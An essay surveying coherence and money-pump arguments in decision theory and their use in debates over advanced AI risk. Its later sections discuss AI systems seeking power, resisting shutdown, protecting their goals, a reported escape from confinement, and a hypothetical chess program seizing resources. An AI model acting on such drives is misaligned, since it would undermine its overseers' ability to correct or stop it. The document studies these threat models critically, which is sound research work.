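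Even a natural target can be weak evidence of a goal if we choose it after seeing the behavior. Suppose the robot makes three twitches and we credit it with a goal if it always goes left, always goes right or strictly alternates. Four of the eight possible sequences qualify (LLL, RRR, LRL and RLR), so a match is worth only 1 bit, just as it was when we wrote down four sequences beforehand. With 20 twitches, still only four sequences qualify, but out of 1,048,576. Chance would produce one of them about once in 262,000 tries, so a match is worth 18 bits. Restricting which patterns can be targets therefore helps when we choose late, because it limits how many targets we could have chosen. How much it helps depends on the length of the record and on our having settled which patterns count before we looked.

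An odd target can still be legitimate if somebody specifies it before the process runs. Suppose a stranger flips a coin 20 times, writes down the results as a sequence of Ls and Rs, and gives it to us in a sealed envelope. The robot then makes 20 twitches that match the sequence exactly. The sequence has no pattern that Goodman, Quine or Lewis would have picked out, but the match is worth the full 20 bits, and we should suspect that somebody programmed the robot to produce it.

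## When two outcomes count as the same: coherence in decision theory

A woman in San Francisco would rather be in San Jose, so she pays $50 to go there. In San Jose she would rather be in Berkeley, and she pays another $50. In Berkeley she would rather be in San Francisco, so she pays $50 to go home. The three trips have cost her $150 and left her where she began. If we write X ≻ Y when she prefers X to Y, her preferences are

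San Jose ≻ San Francisco ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Jose.

No utility function can represent this cycle, because San Jose's utility would have to be higher than itself. So her behavior looks like a counterexample to the claim that any behavior maximizes some function.

Decision theorists call someone like her a money pump, and they use such cases to argue that rational people must have coherent preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, which dates from 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares more about rank when the salaries are close and more about money when they are far apart. He starts with the full professorship, trades it for the assistant professorship because the salary is higher, trades that for the associate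 professorship because the rank is higher, and then trades back to the full professorship for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, so the candidate ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

This simple pump fails against anyone who looks ahead. If the traveler knows that all three offers are coming, she can see in San Jose that going on to Berkeley will leave her back in San Francisco, $150 poorer. So she stays in San Jose, having paid $50 to be in a city she prefers to San Francisco.

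Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence of offers, which the agent also knows in advance. She can pay $50 to stay in San Francisco, which ends the offers. If she declines, she can go to Berkeley for free. If she declines that as well, she can choose between San Jose and San Francisco, both free. Working backward, she sees that she would choose San Jose at the end, and would therefore accept Berkeley before then. The first offer is thus a choice between San Francisco for $50 and Berkeley for free. She prefers San Francisco by more than $50, so she pays to stay, although she could have stayed for free by declining the first two offers and then choosing San Francisco.

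### San Francisco before and after

The cycle disappears if we describe the outcomes more fully. The traveler returns home a little older and with memories of two other cities. We can assign a utility of 0 to San Francisco before the trip, 1 to San Jose with $50 gone, 2 to Berkeley with $100 gone, and 3 to San Francisco after the trip with $150 gone, so that each payment takes her to a better outcome. We can also treat the whole history as one outcome and suppose that she wanted a round trip. People pay to ride sightseeing trains that end where they started without being considered irrational.

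Philosophers call this fine individuation, which means counting two outcomes as different whenever they differ in any detail, including how someone reached them. It also defeats Gustafsson's improved pump. The traveler can say she doesn't mind paying $50 to stay in San Francisco, but very much minds if she could have stayed for free. If those are different outcomes, she can turn down the first offer without contradicting her other preferences. Gustafsson concedes that without restrictions on how we individuate outcomes, any sequence of choices would be compatible with the axioms.

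The psychologist Amos Tversky had argued more generally in *A Critique of Expected Utility Theory* (1975) that the axioms relate preferences among consequences but don't settle what a consequence is. Without some constraint, one can always interpret the consequences so that the axioms hold, and then expected utility theory is empty both as a description of people and as advice to them. A narrow interpretation gives the theory content, but then sensible people sometimes violate it.

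A problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais illustrates this difficulty. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10%, $1 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. After we cancel what the two options have in common, the choices require

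first choice: 0.11 u₁ > 0.10 u₅ + 0.01 u₀

second choice: 0.11 u₁ < 0.10 u₅ + 0.01 u₀

and no three numbers satisfy both. But winning nothing after giving up a certain million may feel much worse than simply winning nothing. If we count it as a separate outcome with utility −2, and set u₀ = 0, u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 1.2, the certain million beats the first gamble by 1 to 0.99, and the chance of $5 million wins the second choice by 0.12 to 0.11. Both choices now maximize expected utility.

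The economist Amartya Sen gives an example without probabilities in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one, because she doesn't want to take the last apple. Her behavior is sensible, but it breaks a standard consistency condition, that someone who chooses an option from a larger set should also choose it from a smaller set that contains it. We can restore consistency if we count taking the last apple and taking one of two as different outcomes. Sen concluded instead that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. We also need to know what the chooser is trying to do, which we know in the guest's case because we understand manners.

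### Maurice goes mountaineering

The best-known case comes from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. He doesn't see choosing Rome over the mountains as cowardly, because he thinks of visiting Rome as cultured.

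His preferences form a cycle, but he has a reason for each of them. The usual response is to split staying at home into two outcomes, which gives

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

This ranking is transitive and seems to describe Maurice better than the cycle did. Broome worried about what else the same move would excuse.

In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Few people would call this rational. But if we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", we can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, which makes Herb's preferences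 as transitive as Maurice's.

We can do this for any pattern of choices between pairs. Suppose that someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If each outcome includes the alternative that was on offer, then the three choices are

A-rather-than-B ≻ B-rather-than-A

B-rather-than-C ≻ C-rather-than-B

C-rather-than-A ≻ A-rather-than-C.

These are six different outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. Choices can violate transitivity only if the same outcome appears in more than one of them, so these can't. If the description of an outcome includes the available alternatives, no behavior can reveal intransitive preferences. The philosopher James Dreier discussed this threat in *Rational Preference* (1996).

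Transitivity at this level of detail also gives Maurice little protection against exploitation. Suppose he is booked to go mountaineering. He pays $10 to go to Rome instead, and then another $10 to stay at home. The exploiter now offers him mountaineering again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays another $10 to go. He is back where he started, with $30 less. Broome replied that this is unfair, because the new offer took away Maurice's option of a day at home without cowardice. He compared it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović objects that the exploiter has no special knowledge and plays no trick on Maurice. If the purpose of transitive preferences is to avoid losses like this one, Maurice hasn't achieved it.

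The danger may be mostly theoretical. According to Filipović, *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) reviewed more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anybody had turned them into money pumps. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what could happen to such people, but it makes the threat of exploitation a weak reason for them to change their preferences.

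### Differences that justify a preference

Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Equivalently, we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality then requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in ways that don't matter. Maurice may count cowardice as a difference because it makes staying at home worse. Herb can't count Volkswagen's presence on the list, since it presumably doesn't affect Fiat's returns.

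If outcomes count as the same whenever reason requires indifference between them, transitivity again rules out some patterns of choice. But this conflicts with a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, on which no preference is irrational by itself and reason forbids only certain combinations of preferences. Broome argued that this view is unstable. If reason never requires indifference between two outcomes, any pattern of choices is acceptable, and if it sometimes does, some preferences are irrational by themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports his argument that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. On this argument, if the other available options change what an option is like, its description should mention them, and if they don't, they shouldn't affect its value.

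Gustafsson adopts a similar rule, treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two rules differ when outcomes are so unlike that nobody should prefer one to the other or consider them equally good. Broome's rule would count these as one outcome, which seems wrong, while Gustafsson's counts them as two.

Gustafsson's rule faces a puzzle about things that seem identical. Suppose you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but you can taste the difference between one and three. If you must be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps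 don't.

He also holds that rationality requires indifference between paying $50 to stay in San Francisco and paying $50 to stay when one could have stayed for free. His improved money pump requires this assumption. But many people would mind the second more, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake.

Filipović's main objection is that we often can't say which differences justify a preference until we have decided which preferences are reasonable. He changes Maurice's story so that if Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains. Maurice would feel silly turning down real mountains and then watching them on television, so he would rather go. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two outcomes, Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat alongside Volkswagen shouldn't count too, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative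 causes. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him.

I would draw a narrower conclusion than Filipović does, that the rule is hard to apply rather than useless.

 

Most cases are clearer than the one with the documentary. The traveler's three payments make sense if she is a sightseer, but not if she only cares which city she sleeps in, so the same behavior can be coherent in one person and incoherent in another. Telling which it is requires a judgment about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't supply.

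### Asking Maurice

Dreier wanted to rescue transitivity without declaring any preference irrational in itself. He suggested looking at how the person distinguishes the options. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But Maurice can imagine staying at home without being cowardly and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Dreier calls such a preference non-practical because no actual choice could express it.

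Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences form a cycle that splitting the outcome hasn't removed. So Dreier can say that transitivity rules out some preferences even when outcomes include their alternatives.

Herb passes this test too. He can say that he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault to Volkswagen, since what he hates is buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Filipović argues that adding such preferences doesn't make Herb's actual choices any less circular, and that we could add them to any cycle. The test also doesn't help with systems that can't answer questions, such as a thermostat or a market. Dreier's extra preferences never show up in behavior, so we would have to make them up for these systems.

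Filipović considers another reply, which leaves the description of outcomes entirely to the chooser. We include everything the person cares about before applying the axioms, and allow no further splitting afterwards. This stops people from changing the description to avoid violating an axiom. However, Herb cares whether Volkswagen is on offer, so his full description already splits Fiat into two outcomes. Filipović traces the problem to using the same interests twice, once to decide what the outcomes are and again to rank them. Whenever someone values an option differently in two comparisons, that difference is a reason to count it as two outcomes.

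### Lotteries over a fixed list

We can avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the list of outcomes before anyone chooses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about preferences among lotteries over a given set of outcomes, and when the set is small, those preferences can easily violate the theorem's axioms.

A second traveler likes Berkeley best, then San Jose, then San Francisco. We can give Berkeley a utility of 1, San Francisco 0, and San Jose an unknown value x. She prefers San Jose for certain to a 60% chance of Berkeley with San Francisco otherwise, so x must be above 0.6. She also prefers a 50% chance of Berkeley to a 90% chance of San Jose, with San Francisco otherwise in both cases, so 0.5 must exceed 0.9x, which puts x below 0.56. No value of x fits both choices. If we asked her about hundreds of other lotteries over these cities, the same x would have to account for all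 her answers.

If every choice had its own outcomes, each new answer would bring new utilities that we could adjust to fit it. Fixing the list of outcomes prevents this, but it doesn't show that the list is a good one. People who give the usual answers to Allais's problem may fairly complain that a list of dollar amounts leaves out their regret.

Adding such details to the list of outcomes creates another problem. The theorem requires preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, including impossible ones, such as a coin flip between Rome and "home, having turned down mountaineering" when nobody has offered mountaineering. If outcomes are described coarsely, the axioms constrain choices we can observe, but reasonable people like Maurice sometimes violate them. Finer descriptions mean that Maurice's choices no longer violate the axioms, but his coherence then depends on many preferences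 about options he could never choose.

Filipović prefers coarse outcomes and accepts that rational people can therefore have intransitive preferences. He proposes that an outcome is something a person can have regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then a single outcome, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic but not irrational. Maurice can avoid cycling through his options by taking the first one he finds acceptable.

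This rule excludes Herb's trick, but not everything that fine individuation allows. Filipović counts $100 stolen and $100 received as a gift as different outcomes, since a person can have either one whatever the alternatives were. By the same reasoning, San Francisco after a round trip differs from San Francisco without one. A ban on mentioning rejected alternatives therefore still allows outcomes that include the traveler's history, and so allows the utility function that gives 1 to whatever she did. To rule out that function, we would also have to limit how much of the past an outcome may include.

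### A shopper who always buys the dearer drink

Economists can test for utility maximization using only purchases. In January, tea costs $1 a packet and coffee costs $2. A shopper spends $10 on five packets of coffee. In February, tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and she spends $10 on five packets of tea.

In January, the five packets of tea would have cost her only $5. She could have bought those and five more packets, so if more is always better, she must like five coffees more than five teas. In February, the five coffees would have cost only $5, so by the same argument she must like five teas more than five coffees. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits both purchases. Without that condition, a constant function would fit any purchases.

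The economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when such a function exists, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967). Suppose that we observe a shopper T times. At observation t, the prices are pₜ and she buys the bundle xₜ, and pₜ · x is what bundle x would cost at those prices. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if she bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. In its modern form, Afriat's theorem is that the following conditions are equivalent, provided that all prices are positive:

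1. Some utility function fits all the purchases, and according to it she could always do slightly better with a slightly different bundle.
2. The purchases contain no cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict.
3. There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of observations s and t, Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).
4. Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amount of every good fits all the purchases.

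The Us are the utilities of the bundles she bought, and each λ is roughly the value of an extra dollar at that observation. In our example, each month's purchase would have cost $5 less than the other's at the other month's prices, so the third condition requires

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 5λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 5λ₂.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Behavior alone can refute the claim that a shopper is maximizing something, even though the claim doesn't specify the shopper's tastes. It can be refuted because it requires that more is better and assumes that a packet of tea in January is the same good as a packet of tea in February.

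If we drop that assumption, the violation goes away. There are then four dated goods, and in neither month could the shopper have bought what she bought in the other. We can give each packet of January coffee or February tea a utility of 3, and each packet of January tea or February coffee a utility of 1. In both months, the more expensive drink then gives 1.5 units of utility per dollar and the cheaper one gives only 1, so she was right to spend all her money on the more expensive one. We can justify any purchases that use up the budget by setting the utility of every dated good equal to its price, because every way of spending $10 is then equally good.

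We can sometimes legitimately count the same purchase on different dates as different outcomes. Nobody thinks a person is inconsistent for paying more for an umbrella on a wet day than on a dry one. But we should have some reason other than rescuing the theory, such as the rain, to think the difference matters to the shopper.

Even without dates, passing the test may provide little information. Suppose a shopper splits $10 between tea and coffee at random each month, with every split equally likely. She violates the condition only if she spends less than a third of her money on tea in January and less than a third on coffee in February, which happens one time in nine. She therefore passes with probability 8/9, and a pass provides only −log₂(8/9), or about 0.17, bits of information. In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987), Stephen Bronars proposed judging such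 tests by how often random shoppers fail them. If prices never changed and only the budget grew, nobody who spent the whole budget could fail, so a pass would provide no information.

### The same device in ethics

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. This seems to conflict with the common view that we should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good. But if the outcome includes the fact that somebody broke a promise, a consequentialist can rank it lower and agree that we should keep our word. Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007), argued that one can recast a very wide range of moral theories in this way, as long as the ranking of outcomes may differ from one person to another. If this worked for every theory, consequentialism would exclude nothing.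 Campbell Brown, in *Consequentialize This* (2011), replied that it fails for some theories once we define consequentialism precisely. Suppose that, on some theory, a woman who has made two promises and can keep only one does wrong whichever she keeps. However we rank her options, at least one is at the top, and a consequentialist must count it as permissible, so no ranking can reproduce that theory.

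## What coherence arguments show about advanced AI

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI use money pumps to argue that highly capable future machines will have coherent preferences and will therefore maximize expected utility. They think this makes the machines dangerous, because nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. This argument must be missing something, since a rock also maximizes some utility function and isn't dangerous.

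### Optimization that removes visible mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the coherence argument, and Richard Ngo quotes his summary in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky argues that an agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Humans can easily find some of these mistakes, and a strong and general optimization process, such as long training, should already have removed those. We therefore shouldn't expect to predict any specific incoherence that a highly optimized machine will display.

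A chess beginner is in a similar position with a strong chess program. The program may have weaknesses, but if the beginner could predict a specific blunder, the programmers would probably have fixed it already.

Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that gets its power from running known algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware while its makers prevent it from improving itself. He gave a 75 percent probability that a machine powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival would have gone through strong, general optimization. Rohin Shah said he would have put it above 95 percent, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant, since many known algorithms are already highly optimized.

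### Shah's objection

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts that a highly capable machine will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer, but objects that everything else will too. The policy indicator makes any policy optimal, so the conclusion is a "vacuous constraint" on what the machine does.

Shah argues that even an intelligent machine could behave like the twitching robot. It could contain a model of the world good enough to predict the results of every action, without the model influencing what the machine does. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the coherence axioms.

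In a later comment, Shah suggested imagining a universe without chance, in which an AI could predict everything. The reasons for worrying about AI don't seem to depend on chance, so they should still apply there. But most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms would have nothing to apply to, and we would learn little more than that the AI's preferences are transitive, which gives us little reason to fear it. On Shah's view, the theorem just provides a short way to describe choices. For example, ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and one ranking of the ten is enough to show which outcome a transitive chooser would pick from each pair. A utility function does the same for gambles, and it can rank any outcome highest.

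Shah also examined two arguments that expected-utility maximizers are dangerous. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that AI systems will tend, among other things, to protect their utility functions from modification. But Omohundro assumes that an AI has goals. The other argument is that maximizing a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. This may be true if the mistake concerns something as broad as what people value. But suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The worst outcome of maximizing this function is that somebody stubs a toe.

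The argument therefore also needs the premise that the machine is goal-directed. Shah thought a machine that contained an explicit utility function and maximized it would usually be goal-directed, because an explicit function would have to be fairly simple. But we can describe a machine as maximizing something even if it doesn't contain such a function.

### A book read every year for a thousand years

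Ngo tried to find a meaning of "coherent" that would give Yudkowsky's prediction some content. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about preferences at a single moment between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction is about what we will observe over time from an agent that doesn't know everything. To connect them, we have to decide whether the agent's preferences are about states or histories.

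If an agent's preferences are about states, it wants to spend its time in the states it likes best, regardless of the order. The traveler who pays to go around in a circle is then incoherent, as Yudkowsky intended. But many reasonable goals are not about states. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. At the end of that time, the state of the world may not show whether anyone read it in 2411, because the records could be missing or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

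If preferences are about whole histories, the author and the musician have coherent goals. But then the traveler does too, because he can want a round trip, and so any other sequence of actions is also coherent.

Ngo concluded that the prediction would have to be about states, but he found problems with that version too. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything, and suitable beliefs can justify almost anything. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state. If you refuse an ice cream and then accept it a second later, most people would call that inconsistent, even though you are now in a new state, with an ice cream and the memory of refusing one. We could exclude such details by considering only the features that people find important, but then the mathematical arguments no longer apply. Ngo recommended dropping formal coherence and talking instead about goal-directedness,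 which is openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument.

A goal can also fall between these two extremes, concerning what happens over a long period but not every movement the agent makes. For example, the state could include a count of how many years in a row someone has read the book. A machine with the author's goal would have reasons to protect libraries, keep the book in print and stay switched on for a thousand years, so it might be just as dangerous as one whose goal concerns only the final state. The danger seems to depend on whether a machine's goals concern the later effects of its actions, which none of the coherence axioms requires.

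### Starting with goals

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Shah's post, agreed with its mathematics but thought he had misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's interpretation, the theorems show that expected-utility maximization is the right way to model an agent that we already assume to be goal-directed. We then need some other reason to expect goal-directed machines. Kosoy thought people would want them, partly because they could help defend us against other dangerous AIs.

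Shah can accept this reading. He wrote that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, and that he aimed his post at readers who had come to believe the theorems prove more. Kosoy also conceded that, without further constraints, it is vacuous to say that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility, and suggested looking for better assumptions. So Shah and Kosoy mostly disagree about what Yudkowsky meant.

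### Histories that nobody distinguishes

Wei Dai tried to give Yudkowsky's argument content by counting two histories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Suppose a robot twitches according to a random sequence R. Nobody cares whether it follows R or some other random sequence, so both belong to the same outcome, and no utility function can assign a utility of 1 to R alone. Dai's rule depends on which differences optimizers in fact ignore, whereas Broome had proposed ignoring the differences that rationality tells us to ignore.

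Shah and Ngo replied that Dai's groups depend on facts about which goals exist in our world, and that if we argue from such facts, it isn't clear why we also need coherence arguments.

The grouping also excludes less than it seems to. We can't give the highest utility to R alone, but we can give it to the whole group that contains R. The robot then still gets the highest utility, but it no longer does better than robots that twitch differently. The grouping doesn't exclude the traveler's loop either, because some people like round trips, so at least one kind of optimizer distinguishes a round trip from staying at home. To form the groups, we also need to know which processes are optimizers. If we counted the twitching robot as one, with R as its target, R would be a separate outcome again.

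### What the robot would do in another room

A stronger reply is based on what a system would do in other circumstances. In a discussion of Shah's post, another researcher argued that coherence theorems apply to real systems in interesting ways. For example, bacteria have limited energy, so we can ask whether a bacterium uses it efficiently when looking for food, and we would learn something even if the answer were no. Shah agreed that the theorems have content when it is clear what counts as a resource. He also conceded that expected-utility maximization isn't vacuous if we know what a system would do in situations that don't arise.

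johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a world without chance and an agent that values only the state at some final time. Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, and a robot can move to any of them at each step. The robot always stays where it is. If we only see it stay in room A, we can say that it likes A best. But let V be the value of ending in a room. Since the robot would stay in A when it could go to B, and would stay in B when it could go to A,

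V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(A),

so A and B have the same value. The same argument applies to C. The robot's policy is therefore optimal only if it is indifferent between all the rooms. In contrast, if the robot goes to B from wherever it starts, we can explain this by giving B the highest value.

The result assumes that the robot's utility depends only on where it ends up. The policy indicator covers what the robot would do from every room, and it assigns 1 to staying put in each. Knowing what a system would do in other circumstances therefore helps only if we also limit what its utilities can be about. Shah said his concession didn't change his main point, because the abstract argument about intelligent machines gives no information about how they would behave in other circumstances.

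### A force toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence depends on how well a creature's behavior fits its actual preferences and beliefs, not on its behavior alone. When they don't fit, the creature is under pressure to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that makes its behavior look perfect.

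Suppose a delivery robot chooses its routes by estimating how long each will take, but an old piece of code always sends it twice around the same roundabout. The extra lap loses time by the robot's own standard, even though we could describe the robot as having a goal of circling the roundabout. Its makers therefore have a reason to delete the code, and so does the robot if it can edit its own software.

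One commenter objected that Grace hadn't explained what makes something inside a machine a preference. Grace tentatively suggested that a preference tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is close to what people mean by goal-directedness. The force she describes is probably real, but it acts on a machine that already has some goals, and the twitching robot has none.

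The force toward coherence could also change a system in more than one way. The delivery robot would become just as coherent if its goals no longer involved time as it would if it lost the bad code. It is more likely to lose the bad code because its makers want their parcels delivered.

### Counting the utility functions that favor power

Shah's examples might be possible but very unusual. In several posts from 2021, including *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, the researcher Alex Turner asked which actions would be best for most utility functions. He argued that if agents care about the distant future and we choose their reward functions at random, optimal behavior tends to lead toward parts of the future that keep more final states available. Only a minority of reward functions favor twitching or doing nothing.

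For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and then go to room A, B or C. If we draw a utility for each of the four final states at random from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best, so there is a 3/4 chance that the robot does best by staying on. With 99 rooms, the chance would be 99/100.

Now suppose the utilities are assigned to sequences of the robot's commands. The robot first gives the command "off" or "on", and then one of three further commands, which do nothing if it is off. Three of the six possible sequences start with "off", so if we draw a utility for each sequence at random, the robot should switch itself off with probability 1/2. It no longer tends to prefer staying on, although it is coherent in both cases.

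Turner's approach gives a reason to expect machines to seek power if their utility functions are about outcomes and resemble random ones. Turner acknowledged that critics could question the second condition, because people don't choose reward functions at random, but he thought this didn't matter much.

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumes instead that extra resources allow an agent to achieve strictly higher utility. Under that assumption, the agent's best strategy uses them. The assumption doesn't hold for a robot that already gets the highest possible utility by twitching.

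### Are there any coherence theorems?

Shah's critics mostly assumed that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. Elliott Thornley denied this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviewed the theorems people usually cite and argued that none of them states this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't state that anything bad happens to an agent that violates its axioms.

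If an agent's preferences violate the completeness axiom, no utility function can represent them. Suppose an agent prefers a cup of coffee to the same cup with a $1 charge, but has no preference between tea and either coffee option because it can't compare them. The agent isn't indifferent, since if tea were exactly as good as both coffee options, those two options would have to be equally good.

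An agent that can't compare tea with coffee might trade free coffee for tea, and then trade the tea for coffee with a $1 charge, losing $1 for nothing. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up free coffee, it won't accept coffee with a charge, even though it still can't compare tea with coffee.

If Thornley is right, an AI could have gaps in its preferences without exposing itself to a money pump. He hopes to use such gaps to design AIs that don't resist being switched off. An AI with these gaps may have no reason to interfere when somebody is about to press the off switch, whereas an AI with complete preferences will often prefer either staying on or being switched off.

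One critic called Thornley's title plainly wrong, because coherence theorems exist and are relevant to agents that act coherently in some sense. The critic also thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and needed to rule out other arguments that could establish it. The objection to the title seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether incomplete preferences must lead to losses. The coffee drinker example shows that they needn't in at least one simple case.

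Thornley and Shah criticize different parts of the argument. Expected-utility maximization excludes some preferences if we describe outcomes coarsely, as tea and coffee, but an agent may be able to avoid losses without maximizing expected utility. If we describe outcomes finely enough, the coffee drinker and everything else maximize expected utility.

### Training that punishes going in circles

The debate under Shah's post resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky wrote that the post had missed how his argument works. Suppose an AI has circular preferences among apples, bananas and cherries, and pays a penny for each trade. Almost any training that grades later outcomes will give lower grades to strategies that go in circles. One could posit a very strong preference for histories with circular trades, but Yudkowsky said that training would eliminate it.

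Another commenter answered that this argument must first give a reason to think the AI cares about outcomes, and then show that a very competent AI that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things. Shah's point was that we can't skip the first step. An AI might want to avoid all planning and act randomly, and getting better at that wouldn't make it dangerous in the same way. The commenter agreed that training could provide the reason, especially since developers already grade their AIs on results. But that reason depends on what developers do, and Yudkowsky hadn't derived it from coherence.

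This answer seems right. Training can remove wasteful habits because it grades behavior by a standard under which they are wasteful. If it rewarded an AI for following a particular circular route, it would strengthen the habit instead. Even when training grades outcomes, it directly penalizes only the circular behavior that worsens those outcomes during training.

Yudkowsky also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of AIs hacking their way out of confinement. He argued that AIs with arbitrary circular preferences would have been too incoherent to succeed. That is plausible, and such a case would be evidence that trained agents can pursue an outcome effectively, but it wouldn't show that coherence alone had given them an outcome to pursue.

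The participants disagreed partly because they used the term "coherence arguments" differently. One used it for a broad family that includes arguments about training and selection. The other used it only for the claim that agents good at steering toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers. Coherence arguments in the broad sense can support goal-directedness because they already include the extra premise.

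Another example is a classroom with a pretend stock market, where the students don't care about making play money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The reply was that these students will soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently. But this depends on the rules, because if the teacher gives everyone new money each morning, nobody has to leave and the students can keep the prices funny all year.

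### Preferences about actions

A LessWrong post from May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, argues that an AI's preferences about its own actions can be coherent and useful. For example, we might want an accountant who never signs a false statement, even if signing one today would prevent two next year. An AI accountant with this preference could be coherent and still do a lot of useful work.

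Shah had made a similar point with Google Maps, which finds good routes but doesn't try to gain control of the roads. Kosoy thought this example wasn't relevant, because Google Maps works within a model of the world that people gave it. An AI that could build its own model of almost any environment would discover that resources and survival are useful for many purposes, but it would still need a purpose to use them for. An AI that cares only about giving honest answers now may know that more computers would help it later and still not want them.

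Even a clear goal may concern only a small part of the world. A chess program tries to win, but the positions it considers don't include its owner's other software. A commenter on Shah's post imagined how training might still produce a program that interferes with that software. The chess program's search uses up the computer's memory, the operating system closes other programs to make room, and the extra memory helps the chess program win. Training then reinforces that kind of search. This could happen even if the chess program didn't have any information about other programs. The example is hypothetical, but the risk would come from the way people train and run the program, and we wouldn't discover it by checking whether the program's preferences are transitive.

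The triviality objection blocks the inference from coherence alone to dangerous goals. It doesn't block arguments that developers will train AIs on long tasks and grade the results, that competition will favor systems that pursue outcomes effectively, or that customers will pay for such systems. One can also argue that most policies are too complicated to build. If a robot receives one bit of information at each step, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories after 300 steps, so a table listing an arbitrary action for each history would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. This rules out most random policies, but a robot that always twitches is still easy to build.

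When Shah wrote his post, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would be enough to produce general intelligence. He later thought it more likely that it would be, and so became more inclined to expect powerful AI systems to have goals, though he still thought it unclear whether such training leads to goals.

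## What rewards on states and actions can and cannot express

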